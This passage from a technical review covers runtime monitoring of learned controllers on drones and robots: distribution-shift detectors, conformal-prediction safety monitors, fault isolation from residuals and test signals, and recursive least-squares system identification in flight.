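The 68 minutes depend on how often aircraft taxi. The data contained 361 evening runs in five hours, more than one a minute. An alarm takes at least 13 runs, and the first failures came only 80 minutes after 5 pm. If aircraft had taxied less than about once every six minutes, the alarm would have come after the first failures. A busy fleet could run that often, but a single delivery drone probably could not.

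Luo and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot that floated over a smooth table and used a camera to steer towards a docking target. After each approach, they stuck another white strip over the target. The method raised an alarm at the 21st approach, and the robot first failed at the 30th. Neither older test raised an alarm before that failure.

### Flagging only harmful shifts

An input-based detector can raise an alarm over a change that makes no difference to flight. Task-driven detection avoids this by comparing results. During training, the method calculates an upper limit on the policy's average cost under training conditions, with 99 per cent confidence. The drone then makes n flights in the new conditions, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Suppose their average exceeds the limit by τ. If the new conditions were no harder than those in training, the probability of so large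 an excess would be at most:

p = exp(−2nτ²)

The method's developers trained a policy to steer a small Parrot Swing drone around upright cylinders using depth images. A flight's cost was 0 if the drone stayed at least 30 centimetres from every obstacle, and rose to 1 as the closest distance fell to zero. The calculated limit was 0.222. To bring p down to 5 per cent with ten flights, τ must be at least 0.39, so the average cost must reach 0.61. This is equivalent to every flight passing within 12 centimetres of an obstacle.

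In simulation, task-driven detection flagged harder obstacle layouts and ignored easier ones. It flagged 0.1 per cent of test sets whose layouts differed from the training set but were no harder for the policy. Two standard detectors, which judge an input by the confidence in the network's output, flagged 96 and 51 per cent of the same test sets.

The results on the real drone were less decisive. Ten flights through easier layouts did not trigger an alarm. Ten flights through harder layouts, with narrower gaps, raised the confidence in a harmful shift to at least 81 per cent, short of the 95 per cent needed for an alarm. By the formula, the same excess cost over about 19 flights would have triggered one. A fan producing wind of about 5 m/s did trigger the alarm. The wind changed neither the depth images nor the policy's output, so a detector that used only those could not have detected it.

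But the drone has to fly badly several times before this alarm sounds. Luo and colleagues warn that performance may fall suddenly, with no earlier decline to detect. A bolt can loosen over many flights without affecting performance, and then drop out. They add that a well-designed system compensates for small faults, as feedback control does for a worn propeller, so its performance may look normal until it can no longer compensate. Detectors that monitor inputs can therefore raise an alarm earlier, but they also raise alarms about changes that would never have caused harm.

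### Abstain or recover?

Lin and Lee dispute what they call "detect and abstain", the usual approach in which a learned component stops making decisions when an alarm flags an input as unfamiliar. They object that needless alarms are harmful. Overcautious medical monitors, for example, endanger patients by causing alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding to warnings. Abstaining also leaves a machine without commands unless a person can take over, and a quadrotor would then fall.

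A simulated experiment by Lin, Dutta and colleagues in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) supports the first objection. They trained a small network to balance a pole on a cart, then changed the pole's length, its mass or the strength of gravity. For many settings, the motion was very unlike the training data, yet the pole stayed well within its safe limits. Heavier poles made little difference, but stronger gravity and some pole lengths caused failures. Each run lasted at most 20 steps, so the experiment can't rule out slower failures.

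Detecting every departure from the training range is most justified when an operator has to prove that a machine is safe. Hodge and colleagues describe the usual form of proof, a safety case, which is a documented argument that the machine is acceptably safe under stated conditions, known as the operational design domain. The argument no longer applies outside those conditions, even if the drone seems to be flying well. An alarm is therefore useful even if no crash would have followed, though the operator still has to decide in advance how the drone should respond.

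When a learned controller abstains, another controller can take over. Ward, Paral and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Resilience of Quadrotors in Underground Environments*, tested this in simulated caves. Their detector, which is related to the distance methods, estimates how probable the shape of the nearby cave is, given the training data. When the probability is low, the drone switches from a fast learned controller to a slower one that plans a collision-free route through a map. The table gives the results of 100 flights per controller in each of two unfamiliar caves.

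| Controller | Pillars: success | Pillars: mean time | Chamber: success | Chamber: mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 71% | 28 s | 76% | 38 s |
| Slower, map-based | 94% | 60 s | 86% | 133 s |
| Switching between them | 92% | 51 s | 84% | 51 s |
| Sampling, not learned | 93% | 37 s | 78% | 41 s |

Switching prevented most of the learned controller's extra crashes among the pillars. In the chamber, the switching system was nearly as safe as the map-based controller and more than twice as fast. But the conventional controller in the last row, which tries out many random command sequences in a model and averages the best, weakens the case for combining the two. Among the pillars, it was about as safe as the switching system and faster, without a detector. A real drone would also need an accurate map of the cave to fall back on the map-based controller, which failed in 6 to 14 per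 cent of flights.

Lin and Lee favour keeping the learned controller in charge and repairing its input. In their example, a program learns to bring new images closer to the training data by choosing a series of corrections, such as removing noise or evening out the brightness. This partly restored the accuracy of image classifiers without retraining them. They have not shown that the method works inside a control loop, where the corrections take time.

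### Predicting a collision instead of a shift

The other half of their proposal, "monitor", replaces the question of whether the input is familiar with whether the machine is about to become unsafe. Lin and colleagues built such a monitor for simulated cars. At every step, it does the following:

1. A learned model takes the last five states of the car and predicts the next five.
2. The monitor calculates a safety score, the smallest predicted distance to any obstacle minus the minimum safe distance.
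3. It compares the score with a margin C, which allows for errors in the prediction. If the score is below C, it raises an alarm.
4. Once the five predicted steps have passed, it calculates the true score and records how much the prediction overestimated it.

Suppose the model predicts that a car will come within 0.75 metres of a wall, and the minimum safe distance is 0.3 metres. The safety score is the difference, 0.45 metres. The monitor raises an alarm if the margin is 0.5 metres, but not if it is 0.2 metres.

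The method for choosing C is called conformal prediction. In the ordinary version, an engineer collects prediction errors under normal conditions and sets C at, say, their 90th percentile. A new error then has about a 90 per cent chance of falling below C, if the old and new errors are exchangeable. A distribution shift breaks that condition, and so does the correlation between successive moments of driving.

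Adaptive conformal prediction changes the percentile as the machine operates. C is the (1 − δₜ) quantile of the recorded errors, and after each step the monitor updates δₜ:

new δₜ = δₜ + γ(δ − e)

Here δ is the target failure rate, γ is the size of the adjustment, and e is 1 if the latest error exceeded C and 0 otherwise. With the experiments' values of δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, an error above C lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which tends to widen the margin, while an error within C raises δₜ by 0.0005. One failure therefore cancels nine successes, so δₜ settles only when about one error in ten exceeds C.

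A wide margin causes many false alarms, so Lin and colleagues also retrain the prediction model on motions that it predicted badly. Retraining made the model worse at predicting some motions that the old one handled well, so they keep both models and choose between them according to the car's recent motion.

The monitor was tested on a small car in a corridor after 5 of the 21 laser distance readings used by its controller were removed. It was also tested on a racing car that had trained with only one other car but was now surrounded by up to five. Recall is the share of safety violations that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct.

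| Method | Missing laser readings: recall | Missing laser readings: precision | More cars: recall | More cars: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 48% | 100% | 82% | 71% |
| Fixed margin | 56% | 85% | 90% | 67% |
| Adaptive margin | 56% | 92% | 97% | 54% |
| Adaptive margin and retraining | 94% | 76% | 98% | 59% |

When laser readings were missing, the adaptive margin predicted no more violations than the fixed one. The improvement came from retraining on data from cars with the same fault. The 94 per cent figure therefore applies once the monitor has data on a fault, and 56 per cent is a better guide to how well it handles a new one. Among the other cars, about two alarms in five were false, so alarm fatigue remains a problem.

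The warnings came 4.8 to 4.9 steps ahead on average, out of a possible five. At 50 steps a second, five steps last a tenth of a second, and a drone flying at 10 m/s travels 1 metre in that time. The drone would have to predict further ahead to have time to turn, and such predictions are usually less accurate.

### What the coverage guarantee promises

The guarantee for the adaptive margin holds under any distribution shift, which sounds stronger than it is. It concerns the probability that the prediction error stays within C, averaged over T steps. With the settings above, that average is at least:

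0.9 − 21/T

The lower limit is 88 per cent over 1,000 steps and 80 per cent over 200 steps, the longest run in the corridor. Over 25 steps it is 6 per cent, so the guarantee is of almost no use in a short emergency. If the monitor raises no alarm throughout the period, the same figure is also a lower limit on the average probability that the car meets its safety condition.

The 90 per cent guarantee does not apply to individual predictions. The failures may be harmless and occur in an open corridor, or they may all occur as the car approaches a sharp corner. Starting from δₜ = 0.1, it takes 23 failures in a row to push δₜ below zero, at which point the margin is unlimited under the theory and the alarm sounds at every step. The guarantee also doesn't mean that the monitor will predict 90 per cent of collisions, and its recall is 56 per cent.

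Ordinary conformal prediction gives a stronger guarantee for each new prediction, but only if the distribution has not shifted. Robust conformal prediction, an intermediate version, allows a shift of limited size. Lin and colleagues estimated that the shifts in their tests exceeded that limit in every setting.

Their monitor also assumes exact knowledge of the car's state, the map and the obstacles. In the tests, the controller received the faulty laser readings, while the monitor received the car's true position. On a drone, a drifting barometer could give both a wrong altitude, and the margin might stay small because the monitor would check its predictions against equally wrong measurements.

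### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

A practical system can combine several detectors, and Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured how much this helps. Their network finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, and three monitors decide whether to trust it:

- An operating-conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and orientation are within the planned approach.
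- An input monitor checks the image's brightness, colour saturation, randomness and number of edges against the training images.
- A model monitor checks whether the network's internal features lie within the ranges they had for correct detections in training.

The three monitors check for different problems, which Hodge and colleagues illustrate with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain but may be almost absent from the training data. The detector may also have failed to learn a sign that was in its training data, in which case the input resembles the training data but the answer is wrong.

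The network made an error on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 simulated images of runways that it had not trained on. Together, the monitors rejected 48 per cent of the images with errors, but also 39 per cent of those the network had handled correctly, so the error rate among the accepted images fell only from 20.2 to 17.7 per cent. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 41 per cent of the errors.

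The model monitor was the most selective. About 38 per cent of the images it rejected contained an error, compared with 22 per cent for the operating-conditions monitor and 21 per cent for the input monitor, which is hardly better than chance. This is partly because those two monitors are designed to detect unusual conditions rather than errors.

The input monitor did much better on damaged images. Under the heaviest random noise, the network was wrong in 82 per cent of images, and the input monitor rejected every one. The model monitor caught only 6 per cent of these errors, perhaps because the noise disrupted the features it relied on. But the input monitor also rejected nearly every image with light noise, even though the network was still right 68 per cent of the time. Its four measurements were also poor at detecting a medium blur like that of frosted glass. The network was wrong in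 39 per cent of the blurred images, and the input monitor caught fewer than one in six of those errors.

Dario and colleagues conclude that false rejections are still too common for safety-critical systems. But they scored each image separately, and an aircraft takes many images as it lands. When a few images are rejected, a state estimator can rely on its inertial sensors, as the TU Delft racing drone did, but it can't do so for long if fog makes the monitor reject every image until touchdown.

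## Working out which component has changed

An alarm shows that conditions have changed, but the right response depends on which component changed. Working this out is called fault isolation. For example, a landing aircraft may reject one image after another because its camera is failing or because the runway is unfamiliar. A failing camera needs replacing, while an unfamiliar runway calls for more training images. Similarly, a drone whose motors work harder than usual may have a worn motor that needs repair, or it may just be carrying a heavier parcel.

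### Residual signatures

An engineer with a physical model can calculate several residuals and compare their pattern with the pattern that each fault would cause, known as its signature. Four residuals are useful on a drone:

- **Thrust:** the measured acceleration along the rotors' axis, minus the acceleration predicted from the rotor speeds and the mass.
- **Sideways force:** the accelerometer's sideways reading, minus the drag expected in calm air.
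- **Rotation:** the measured change in rotation rate, minus the change predicted from the rotor speeds.
- **Velocity:** the satellite receiver's velocity, minus the state estimator's prediction.

| Change | Thrust | Sideways force | Rotation | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased forward accelerometer | No | Yes, fixed relative to the body | No | At first, and again when the drone turns |
| Weak rotor | Yes | No | Yes | No |
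| Steady horizontal wind | Hardly | Yes, fixed relative to the compass | Hardly | No |
| Wrong mass (centred parcel) | Yes | Hardly | No | No |

A weak rotor or a wrong mass doesn't affect the velocity residual, because the estimator predicts velocity from the gyroscopes and accelerometers without using the thrust model.

Suppose one rotor of a 1-kilogram drone has lost 10 per cent of its thrust. For the drone to hover, that rotor must spin at a speed that would give a healthy rotor 0.27 newtons more thrust, so the thrust residual is −0.27 m/s². A centred 28-gram parcel produces the same thrust residual but no rotation residual. With the weak rotor, the model also wrongly predicts that the drone will roll. If the rotor is 0.1 metres from the roll axis and the drone's moment of inertia is 0.005 kg m², the rotation residual is about 5.5 rad/s².

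*A Data-driven Approach to Actuator and Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation and Estimation* (2016) describes a common way to automate this comparison. An engineer builds a bank of filters, each insensitive to one fault and sensitive to all the others. When a fault occurs, every filter but one reacts, and the fault is the one that filter is insensitive to. This method assumes a single fault, and the paper's own scheme can't handle simultaneous sensor and actuator faults.

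### Wind or a biased accelerometer?

Some faults can't be told apart until the drone manoeuvres. In a calm hover, the sideways accelerometers read zero because, according to *Improved State Estimation in Quadrotor MAVs* (2015), they respond to a force that depends on the drone's velocity, not to gravity.

Suppose the forward accelerometer reads 0.5 m/s² towards the tail. A headwind could cause this reading, with the drone leaning forward by about 3 degrees to stay in place. An accelerometer bias of 0.5 m/s² can produce the same log even though the drone is level in calm air. The estimator has to reconcile the reading with an unchanging satellite position, and it can do so by wrongly estimating a forward lean of 3 degrees, as if the drone were leaning into a headwind.

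A quick half-turn on the spot distinguishes wind from accelerometer bias. After the turn, a real wind comes from behind and the accelerometer registers 0.5 m/s² towards the nose, whereas a biased accelerometer still registers 0.5 m/s² towards the tail. The estimator tracks the turn with the gyroscopes, so the lean it had inferred keeps the same compass direction and no longer accounts for the biased reading. The mismatch of 1 m/s² would make the predicted velocity wrong by 1 m/s after one second.

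### Separate monitors for inputs and outputs

Engineers seldom have an equation that predicts a camera image from the drone's state. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) therefore places statistical monitors at different points in a learned system. Each is a recency test like that of Luo and colleagues.

The experiment used the simulated aircraft that taxis by camera. One monitor received the images, and the other received the vision network's outputs, which are the estimated distance from the centre line and the heading error. The team reasoned that a degraded camera changes the images but not the distribution of the outputs. A new airport with a wider runway also changes the outputs, because the aircraft strays further from the centre line. An alert from the input monitor alone therefore indicates that the camera needs replacing, and an alert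 from the output monitor indicates that the network needs retraining on new data.

To simulate a failing camera, the team gradually added noise to the images. For the new airport, they used 200 image sequences from New York's JFK. They also tested the method on the real robot that floats over a table. The results table gives the average number of samples before the correct monitor raised an alert, with an older martingale test for comparison.

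| Test | Change | Hindy and colleagues | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated aircraft | Degraded camera | 14.92 | 38.10 |
| Simulated aircraft | New airport | 21.73 | 62.80 |
| Floating robot | Degraded camera | 23.45 | 31.9 |
| Floating robot | New starting position | 18.20 | 58.3 |

Neither method raised a false alarm or missed a shift in the 100 simulated trials of each condition. The new method was 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as the older one.

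The robot test was easier than it sounds. The "new environment" was a starting point about one metre from the original on the same table. The monitored output was the robot's position relative to the target, so moving the start was bound to change it. The team added the noise to images recorded earlier, so the robot never steered with a degraded camera.

Using two monitors raises the limit on the chance of a false alarm from 1 to 2 per cent. This guarantee applies only when nothing has changed, so it does not limit how often the method identifies the wrong component after a real change.

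### Does a degraded sensor leave the outputs unchanged?

Hindy and colleagues' own results contradict the assumption that it does. In another experiment, they ran both monitors on every change and added a third, which used the image features that responded most strongly to brightness. The table gives the average number of samples before each monitor raised an alert.

| Change | Input monitor | Output monitor | Brightness monitor |
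|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded camera | 15.51 | 26.15 | No alert |
| New airport | 22.72 | 16.41 | No alert |
| Images half as bright | 22.98 | 28.75 | 17.72 |

Camera noise also triggered the output monitor, about 11 samples after the input monitor. The noise made the network's estimates so poor that the aircraft eventually left the runway. The assumption can hold for mild noise that the network tolerates, but it is least reliable when the fault is serious enough to need repair.

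The diagnosis therefore depends on which monitor reacts first. This method was right in every trial with a degraded camera or a new airport, but the margin was small. At the new airport, the output monitor was only 6 samples ahead of the input monitor. In the earlier experiment, the output monitor took 5 samples longer to detect the same kind of change. The order could also depend on how quickly the noise grows and how easily each network learns, so an engineer would have to check it again for a different machine.

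The brightness monitor is closer to a residual signature because it did not react to the other two changes. It reacted first in 89 per cent of the trials with darker images. In the rest, the input monitor reacted first, and an operator following the rule would have replaced a working camera.

*WATCH* (2025) extends the martingale approach with monitors that adapt to mild covariate shifts and raise an alarm only for harmful shifts. They then classify a harmful shift as either a concept shift or a covariate shift too extreme to adapt to. This helps an engineer decide whether old training data is still correct, but it doesn't identify which component changed, because a biased sensor and a heavier load can both cause a concept shift.

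### What the right repair is worth

Hindy and colleagues also measured how much a correct diagnosis improves the network's estimates. The mean squared error was 0.17 before any change. The table shows the error after each repair.

| Change | No repair | Retraining on all data equally | Repair meant for the other change | Matching repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded camera | 0.885 | 0.549 | 0.428 | 0.175 |
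| New airport | 0.771 | 0.430 | 0.759 | 0.225 |

Replacing the camera achieved almost nothing at the new airport, where the camera still worked. When the camera was degraded, retraining on its newest images halved the error, but replacing it nearly eliminated the damage to performance. This is unsurprising because the camera was simulated, and replacing it restored the original images.

The team then simulated 1,000 samples of operation with changes at random times, in which the aircraft crashed if a change went unrepaired for 45 samples. Repairs prompted by the monitors prevented every crash. With scheduled maintenance, which applied every repair at fixed intervals, there were 3.5 to 5.6 crashes on average. Scheduled maintenance had a lower average error than the monitors (0.248 versus 0.281) when it was twice as frequent as the changes, but there were still 3.8 crashes. The monitors' success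 depends on the 45-sample limit, because they need at least 13 samples to raise an alert and could not prevent a crash that happened after 10.

A repair that doesn't match the change can also do harm. In *TRIAGE*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested two signals on a simulated robot arm that lifts a cube. The first measures how unusual the observation is, using the Mahalanobis distance. The second measures how badly five learned dynamics models predict the next observation. The team trained these models on noisy inputs paired with the correct outcomes, so that sensor noise would not look like a change in dynamics. An unusual observation triggers a clean-up of the sensor data, and a poor prediction triggers a 30 per cent reduction in the arm's commands.

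With a cube twice as heavy as in training, the arm succeeded in 72.4 per cent of attempts without intervention. Constantly cleaning up the sensor data, which was already correct, reduced this to 64.8 per cent. With noisy sensors and the normal cube, constantly weakening the commands reduced success from 63.8 to 58.4 per cent. With both the heavier cube and noisy sensors, the arm succeeded in 80.4 per cent of attempts if each signal triggered only its own repair, and in 59.4 per cent if either signal triggered both.

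The sensor repair is unrealistic, however, because it averages five new noisy readings generated from the simulator's true state, which a real robot doesn't have. Averaging also wouldn't remove a constant bias, because every reading would contain it.

### Finding the faulty sensor

Replacing a failed sensor requires knowing which one has failed. *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (Ziegler, Özen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for a policy whose inner workings are inaccessible. The tests used a simulated Go2, a four-legged robot.

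They first fitted a simpler model that predicts the policy's joint commands. It consists of a regular walking rhythm plus a correction, which is a sum of separate contributions from the sensor inputs. The diagnosis then works as follows:

1. The monitor compares each correction with its normal value at the same point in the stride.
2. It flags corrections that differ from normal by more than two standard deviations.
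3. It adds up how far each sensor's contribution pushed the flagged corrections in the abnormal direction.
4. It blames the sensor with the highest total.

The software then leaves the policy unchanged and either replaces that sensor's reading with its normal value for that point in the stride, or estimates the sensor's bias and subtracts it from the reading.

The method identified the faulty sensor in 27 of 37 cases. In the repair tests, the robot walked properly in 259 of 640 episodes without repair and in 429 with it. Knowing the true fault would have raised this to 451, so wrong diagnoses made relatively little difference. Those diagnoses used recordings of earlier failures. When the monitor had to detect, diagnose and repair the fault within the same episode, the robot walked properly in 382 episodes. The monitor usually acted after about 5.5 seconds, the earliest time the rules allowed,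 which would be too late for many faults on a drone.

Ziegler and colleagues chose 10 of the faults partly because an early version of the method did well on them. The method identified 8 of those 10 and 19 of the other 27. A second simplified model predicted the policy's normal commands equally well but identified only 5 faults, so accurate prediction alone doesn't make a model useful for diagnosis. All 37 faults were in the sensors. The method has no category for a weak motor, so if one caused abnormal corrections, the monitor could only attribute them to a sensor.

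### Changes that leave the data the same

Some changes are invisible until the machine moves. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two possible starting positions. At first, a robot starts on the left in 70 per cent of runs, and its camera shows the correct side. Later, it starts on the left in 30 per cent of runs and its camera image is mirrored, so the camera still shows it on the left in 70 per cent of runs.

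The robot now starts on the right in 70 per cent of runs, but the camera is mirrored, so the first images still look like starts on the left in 70 per cent of runs. A monitor that compares these images with the training data detects no difference. Neither does a monitor on the policy's outputs, because the same images lead to the same commands.

The change becomes detectable when the robot moves left and its camera images show it moving right. The images alone can't identify the cause, because reversed steering with the same camera and starting positions as before would have produced exactly the same images after every command. A second sensor could identify it. If the robot is told to turn left and a gyroscope registers a left turn, the steering works and the camera is at fault.

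Damage can also stay hidden because the current task doesn't use the damaged part. A fault in an unused robot joint, for example, doesn't change the data, so collecting more of the same data can't reveal it. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call such changes dormant. To find them, their method has the robot make short test movements and compares each response with those expected from a healthy part and from a weakened one.

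The method updates the probability of a fault after each response. Suppose a motor has a 10 per cent chance of being weak, and a response is eight times as likely from a weak motor as from a healthy one. The probability that the motor is weak rises to 47 per cent after one such response and to 88 per cent after two independent ones. The method chooses the next test by weighing its expected benefit to future tasks against its drawbacks. It assumes that at most one part has changed.

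### Test signals on a quadrotor

A flying drone uses all its rotors, but normal flight may still not show whether a rotor has weakened or the load has changed. If the 28-gram parcel from the earlier example hangs directly beneath one rotor, that rotor has to spin faster in hover by exactly as much as if it had lost 10 per cent of its thrust. Climbing doesn't help, because both effects grow in proportion to total thrust. To tell them apart, the drone has to change how the rotors share the load. Running the suspect rotor more slowly and the others faster reduces the thrust missing from a weak rotor but doesn't change the parcel's weight.

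*Excitation Operator based Fault Separation Applied to a Quadrotor UAV* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach to distinguish between lost thrust, an off-centre load and an ageing motor that responds more slowly. The method temporarily gives up control of the drone's heading so that one rotor can follow a test signal while the other three keep the drone in the air.

The test starts with a constant command signal. Once the motor has settled, its response time no longer affects thrust, so any missing thrust must have another cause. The signal then rises and falls regularly, and a slow motor can't fully follow it. In the paper's motor model, the motor delivers a fraction 1/(1 + T²β²) of the commanded variation in thrust, where T is the motor's time constant and β is the signal's frequency in radians per second. At 10 radians per second, a motor with a time constant of 0.04 seconds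 delivers 86 per cent of the commanded variation. If ageing doubles the time constant, it delivers 61 per cent.

In 1,000 simulated flights, the method misdiagnosed 3.7 per cent of cases, compared with 5.1 and 6.3 per cent for two existing methods. On a real 1.1-kilogram quadrotor with faults simulated in software, the average tracking error rose from 14 to 31 centimetres during the test's varying signal, which makes the test risky near a wall. The test is still useful in open air, because the error fell to 8 centimetres afterwards, when the controller could compensate for the fault it had found.

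A sudden and complete rotor failure is easier to isolate and needs no test signal. In *Fast Fault Detection on a Quadrotor using Onboard Sensors*, Strack van Schijndel, Sun and de Visser (2021) tested their method on recorded data from real flights containing 26 propeller ejections. The method detected all of them within about 30 to 130 milliseconds, without a false alarm.

Wibowo and colleagues leave the general problem of identifying an unknown cause from observed data to future work. The quadrotor methods solve a narrower problem, because they start from a short list of possible faults and a physical model of how each would affect the measurements. They also work for a drone with a learned policy, since the residuals compare the drone's motion with a model of the drone and don't depend on how the controller computed its commands. However, these methods can't diagnose a policy that outputs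 the wrong commands in an unfamiliar scene if the drone carries out those commands perfectly.

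## System identification and adaptation in flight

Fault isolation identifies the component that changed, but not always the size of the change. To compensate for a weak rotor, a controller also needs an estimate of how much thrust the rotor has lost. System identification provides such estimates by fitting a dynamics model or physical parameters to the machine's recorded inputs and outputs.

### Fitting a model to recordings

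An engineer chooses a model, which is an equation with some unknown parameters, and records the machine's inputs and outputs. A program then finds the parameter values that bring the model's predictions closest to the recorded outputs.

Suppose the engineer clamps a drone to a force sensor and models the reading y, in newtons, as:

y = k u + b

Here u is the throttle setting, k is the thrust gain and b is the sensor's offset. Least squares, the usual fitting method, chooses the k and b that minimize the sum of (y − k u − b)² over all the readings. With ū and ȳ as the average throttle and the average reading, the solution is:

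k = Σ(u − ū)(y − ȳ) / Σ(u − ū)², and b = ȳ − k ū

If the engineer tests only a throttle of 1 and the sensor reads 9.81 newtons, every pair with k + b = 9.81 fits exactly. The formula for k gives zero divided by zero, and more readings at the same throttle would not help. Adding one reading of 14.0 newtons at a throttle of 1.5 gives k = 4.19/0.5 = 8.38 and b = 1.43.

If the drone weighs 1 kilogram and its software assumes k = 9.81 and b = 0, the software will choose a throttle of 1 to hover. The rotors will then produce only 8.38 newtons, and the drone will accelerate downwards at 1.43 m/s².

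The two throttle settings also have to be far enough apart. If each reading has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 newtons, the estimate of k from readings at 1 and 1.5 has a standard deviation of 0.28. From readings at 1.00 and 1.01, it is 14, which is larger than k itself. Reaching the same precision at the closer settings would take 2,500 times as many readings.

### Updating the estimate with each reading

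In flight, new readings keep arriving and the parameters may change. Recursive least squares updates the estimate after each reading instead of solving the whole problem again. Goel, Bruce and Bernstein (2020), in *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting*, give the update in a form that reads as follows for one measurement at a time:

new P = (P − P φᵀφ P / (λ + φ P φᵀ)) / λ

new θ = θ + (new P) φᵀ (y − φ θ)

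Here θ is the list of parameters, (k, b) in the example, and φ is the list of numbers that multiply them, (u, 1). As in a Kalman filter, the method corrects the estimate by a gain times the residual, and the matrix P is large where the parameters are uncertain. The forgetting factor λ reduces the influence of old data, so a reading from n steps ago counts λⁿ times as much as the latest one. According to Goel and colleagues, engineers typically find a suitable λ between 0.99 and 0.9999 by trial and error.

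For a single parameter with a constant input of 1, the gain settles at 1 − λ. The table shows the effect of λ at 100 readings a second.

| Forgetting factor λ | Time to follow 63% of a sudden change | Noise in the estimate, as a share of the noise in one reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 s | 7.1% |
| 0.999 | 10 s | 2.2% |
| 0.9999 | 100 s | 0.7% |

An estimator that responds to changes ten times as fast gives an estimate about three times as noisy. Yang and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for INDI and L1 adaptive control, which estimate the disturbance directly.

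Some methods vary the forgetting factor λ during flight, keeping it close to 1 while predictions are good and lowering it when errors grow. Nguyen (2025), in *Fast RLS Identification Leveraging the Linearized System Sparsity*, simulated a quadrotor whose mass changed abruptly. λ dropped to about 0.45, which leaves a reading from three steps earlier with only 9 per cent of its weight. About 5 seconds later, the drone was following its path closely again. Nguyen sped up the identification by estimating only the 12 numbers that describe how thrust and torque affect the motion and treating the rest of the model as known.

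### Why smooth flight starves the estimator

A drone in a steady hover hardly changes its throttle, so its data resemble force readings taken at a single setting. *Taylor-Informed Predictive Cost Adaptive Control for Quadrotors with Online Gravity-Trim Adaptation* (2026) estimates a similar pair of parameters for a quadrotor's vertical motion, a thrust coefficient and a constant. Another sensor can sometimes help separate such a pair (constant height, for example, implies that thrust equals weight), but no sensor can measure drag at 20 m/s while the drone hovers.

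The data must be persistently exciting to determine all the parameters, which means every window of some fixed length must contain enough variation. The sum of φᵀφ over each window must stay above a fixed positive level in every direction. In the example with k and b, the determinant of this sum for n readings is n² times the variance of the throttle. It is 0 for two readings at a throttle of 1, and 0.25 for one reading at 1 and one at 1.5. Goel and colleagues note that a sine wave varies enough to identify two parameters, and white noise enough to identify any number.

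The condition applies to every window because the estimator keeps discarding old data. At constant throttle, new readings determine the sum k + b but not k and b separately. The older information that separated them fades, and P grows by a factor of 1/λ with each reading. With λ = 0.99 and 100 readings a second, P grows about 23,000-fold in ten seconds of hovering. *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation* (2020) calls this problem estimator windup. A slight change in throttle, combined with ordinary sensor noise, can then push the estimates of k and b far from their true values.

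A controller that flies very smoothly removes the variation in the data that its estimator needs. If the controller uses the resulting estimates, the drone can suddenly oscillate after a long calm period, which is called bursting. The oscillation varies the data, which corrects the estimates and calms the drone, and the cycle can then start again.

Small prediction errors don't rule out this danger. Goel and colleagues prove that, without sensor noise, the prediction error shrinks to zero whether or not the data are persistently exciting. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021) point out in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* that this also means a controller can track its target well without learning the correct parameters. Knowing k + b may be enough for a drone that only hovers, but the error in k becomes important when the drone has to climb hard.

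One remedy is to forget old data only where new data replace them. Goel and colleagues propose a version of this, as does *SIFt-RLS* (2024). At constant throttle, such an estimator would keep updating k + b but preserve what it had learned about how the sum divides between k and b. That division may have changed in the meantime, however. If a propeller chips while the sensor's offset drifts the other way, the estimator keeps the old values, and P does not show that they are out of date.

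Adaptation can cause instability even when the data are varied. The MIT rule of 1958, an early method for aircraft autopilots, adjusted a controller's parameters in whatever direction reduced the tracking error. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that it could become unstable, especially if the adjustment lagged behind the measured error. Later rules came with proofs of stability, but these did not cover outside disturbances or dynamics missing from the model. Engineers then required persistent excitation or modified the rules, for example by adding a term that limits parameter drift. Neural-Fly's pull towards zero also limits this drift.

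### What deliberate probing costs

A drone can create the variation it needs by moving deliberately, but this interferes with its task. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace this conflict to Alexander Feldbaum's 1960 concept of dual control, in which each command should both probe the system and keep it stable. The controller has to probe enough to learn without making its control poor.

An experiment at TU Delft shows an extreme case. Blaha, Smeur and Remes (2024), in *Control of Unknown Quadrotors from a Single Throw*, launched a small quadrotor 3.5 to 4 metres into the air, with no control parameters for the software to start from. The software had to identify 52 parameters before the drone hit the ground:

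1. It ran each motor in turn through two sudden steps and a decreasing ramp, which took 450 milliseconds in total.
2. Recursive least squares estimated how each rotor affected the drone's forces and rotation, and how each motor responded to commands.
3. A conventional controller used the results to stop the rotation, level the drone and fly it to a target position.

There was no feedback control during the 450 milliseconds, long enough for an object in free fall to drop about a metre from rest. Less than 100 milliseconds of extreme motor input can spin a quadrotor faster than its gyroscope's limit of 2,000 degrees per second, after which the software could no longer track its orientation. The program therefore cut a motor's test short if the rotation used up too much of the remaining margin below that limit. Gentler pulses would have been safer, but sensor noise could have hidden their effects.

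The drone stabilized itself in all 57 launches, though Blaha and colleagues had suitable logs for only the last 20. These logs also show that a model can predict motion well and still be unusable for control. Before the test pulses, the estimates for three of the four motors had not converged. The model still reproduced the measured rotation, but a controller using those estimates could not have flown the drone.

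The identified values differed from bench measurements. The motors' time constant was about 26 milliseconds in flight and 20 on the bench, and the estimated effect of one rotor on yaw was more than twice its calculated value. Blaha and colleagues suggest that airflow in flight and the shape of the frame explain part of the difference, and note that the bench values also contain errors. In 1,000 simulations of randomly built quadrotors, where the true values were known, the typical error was mostly below 10 per cent and every drone stabilized.

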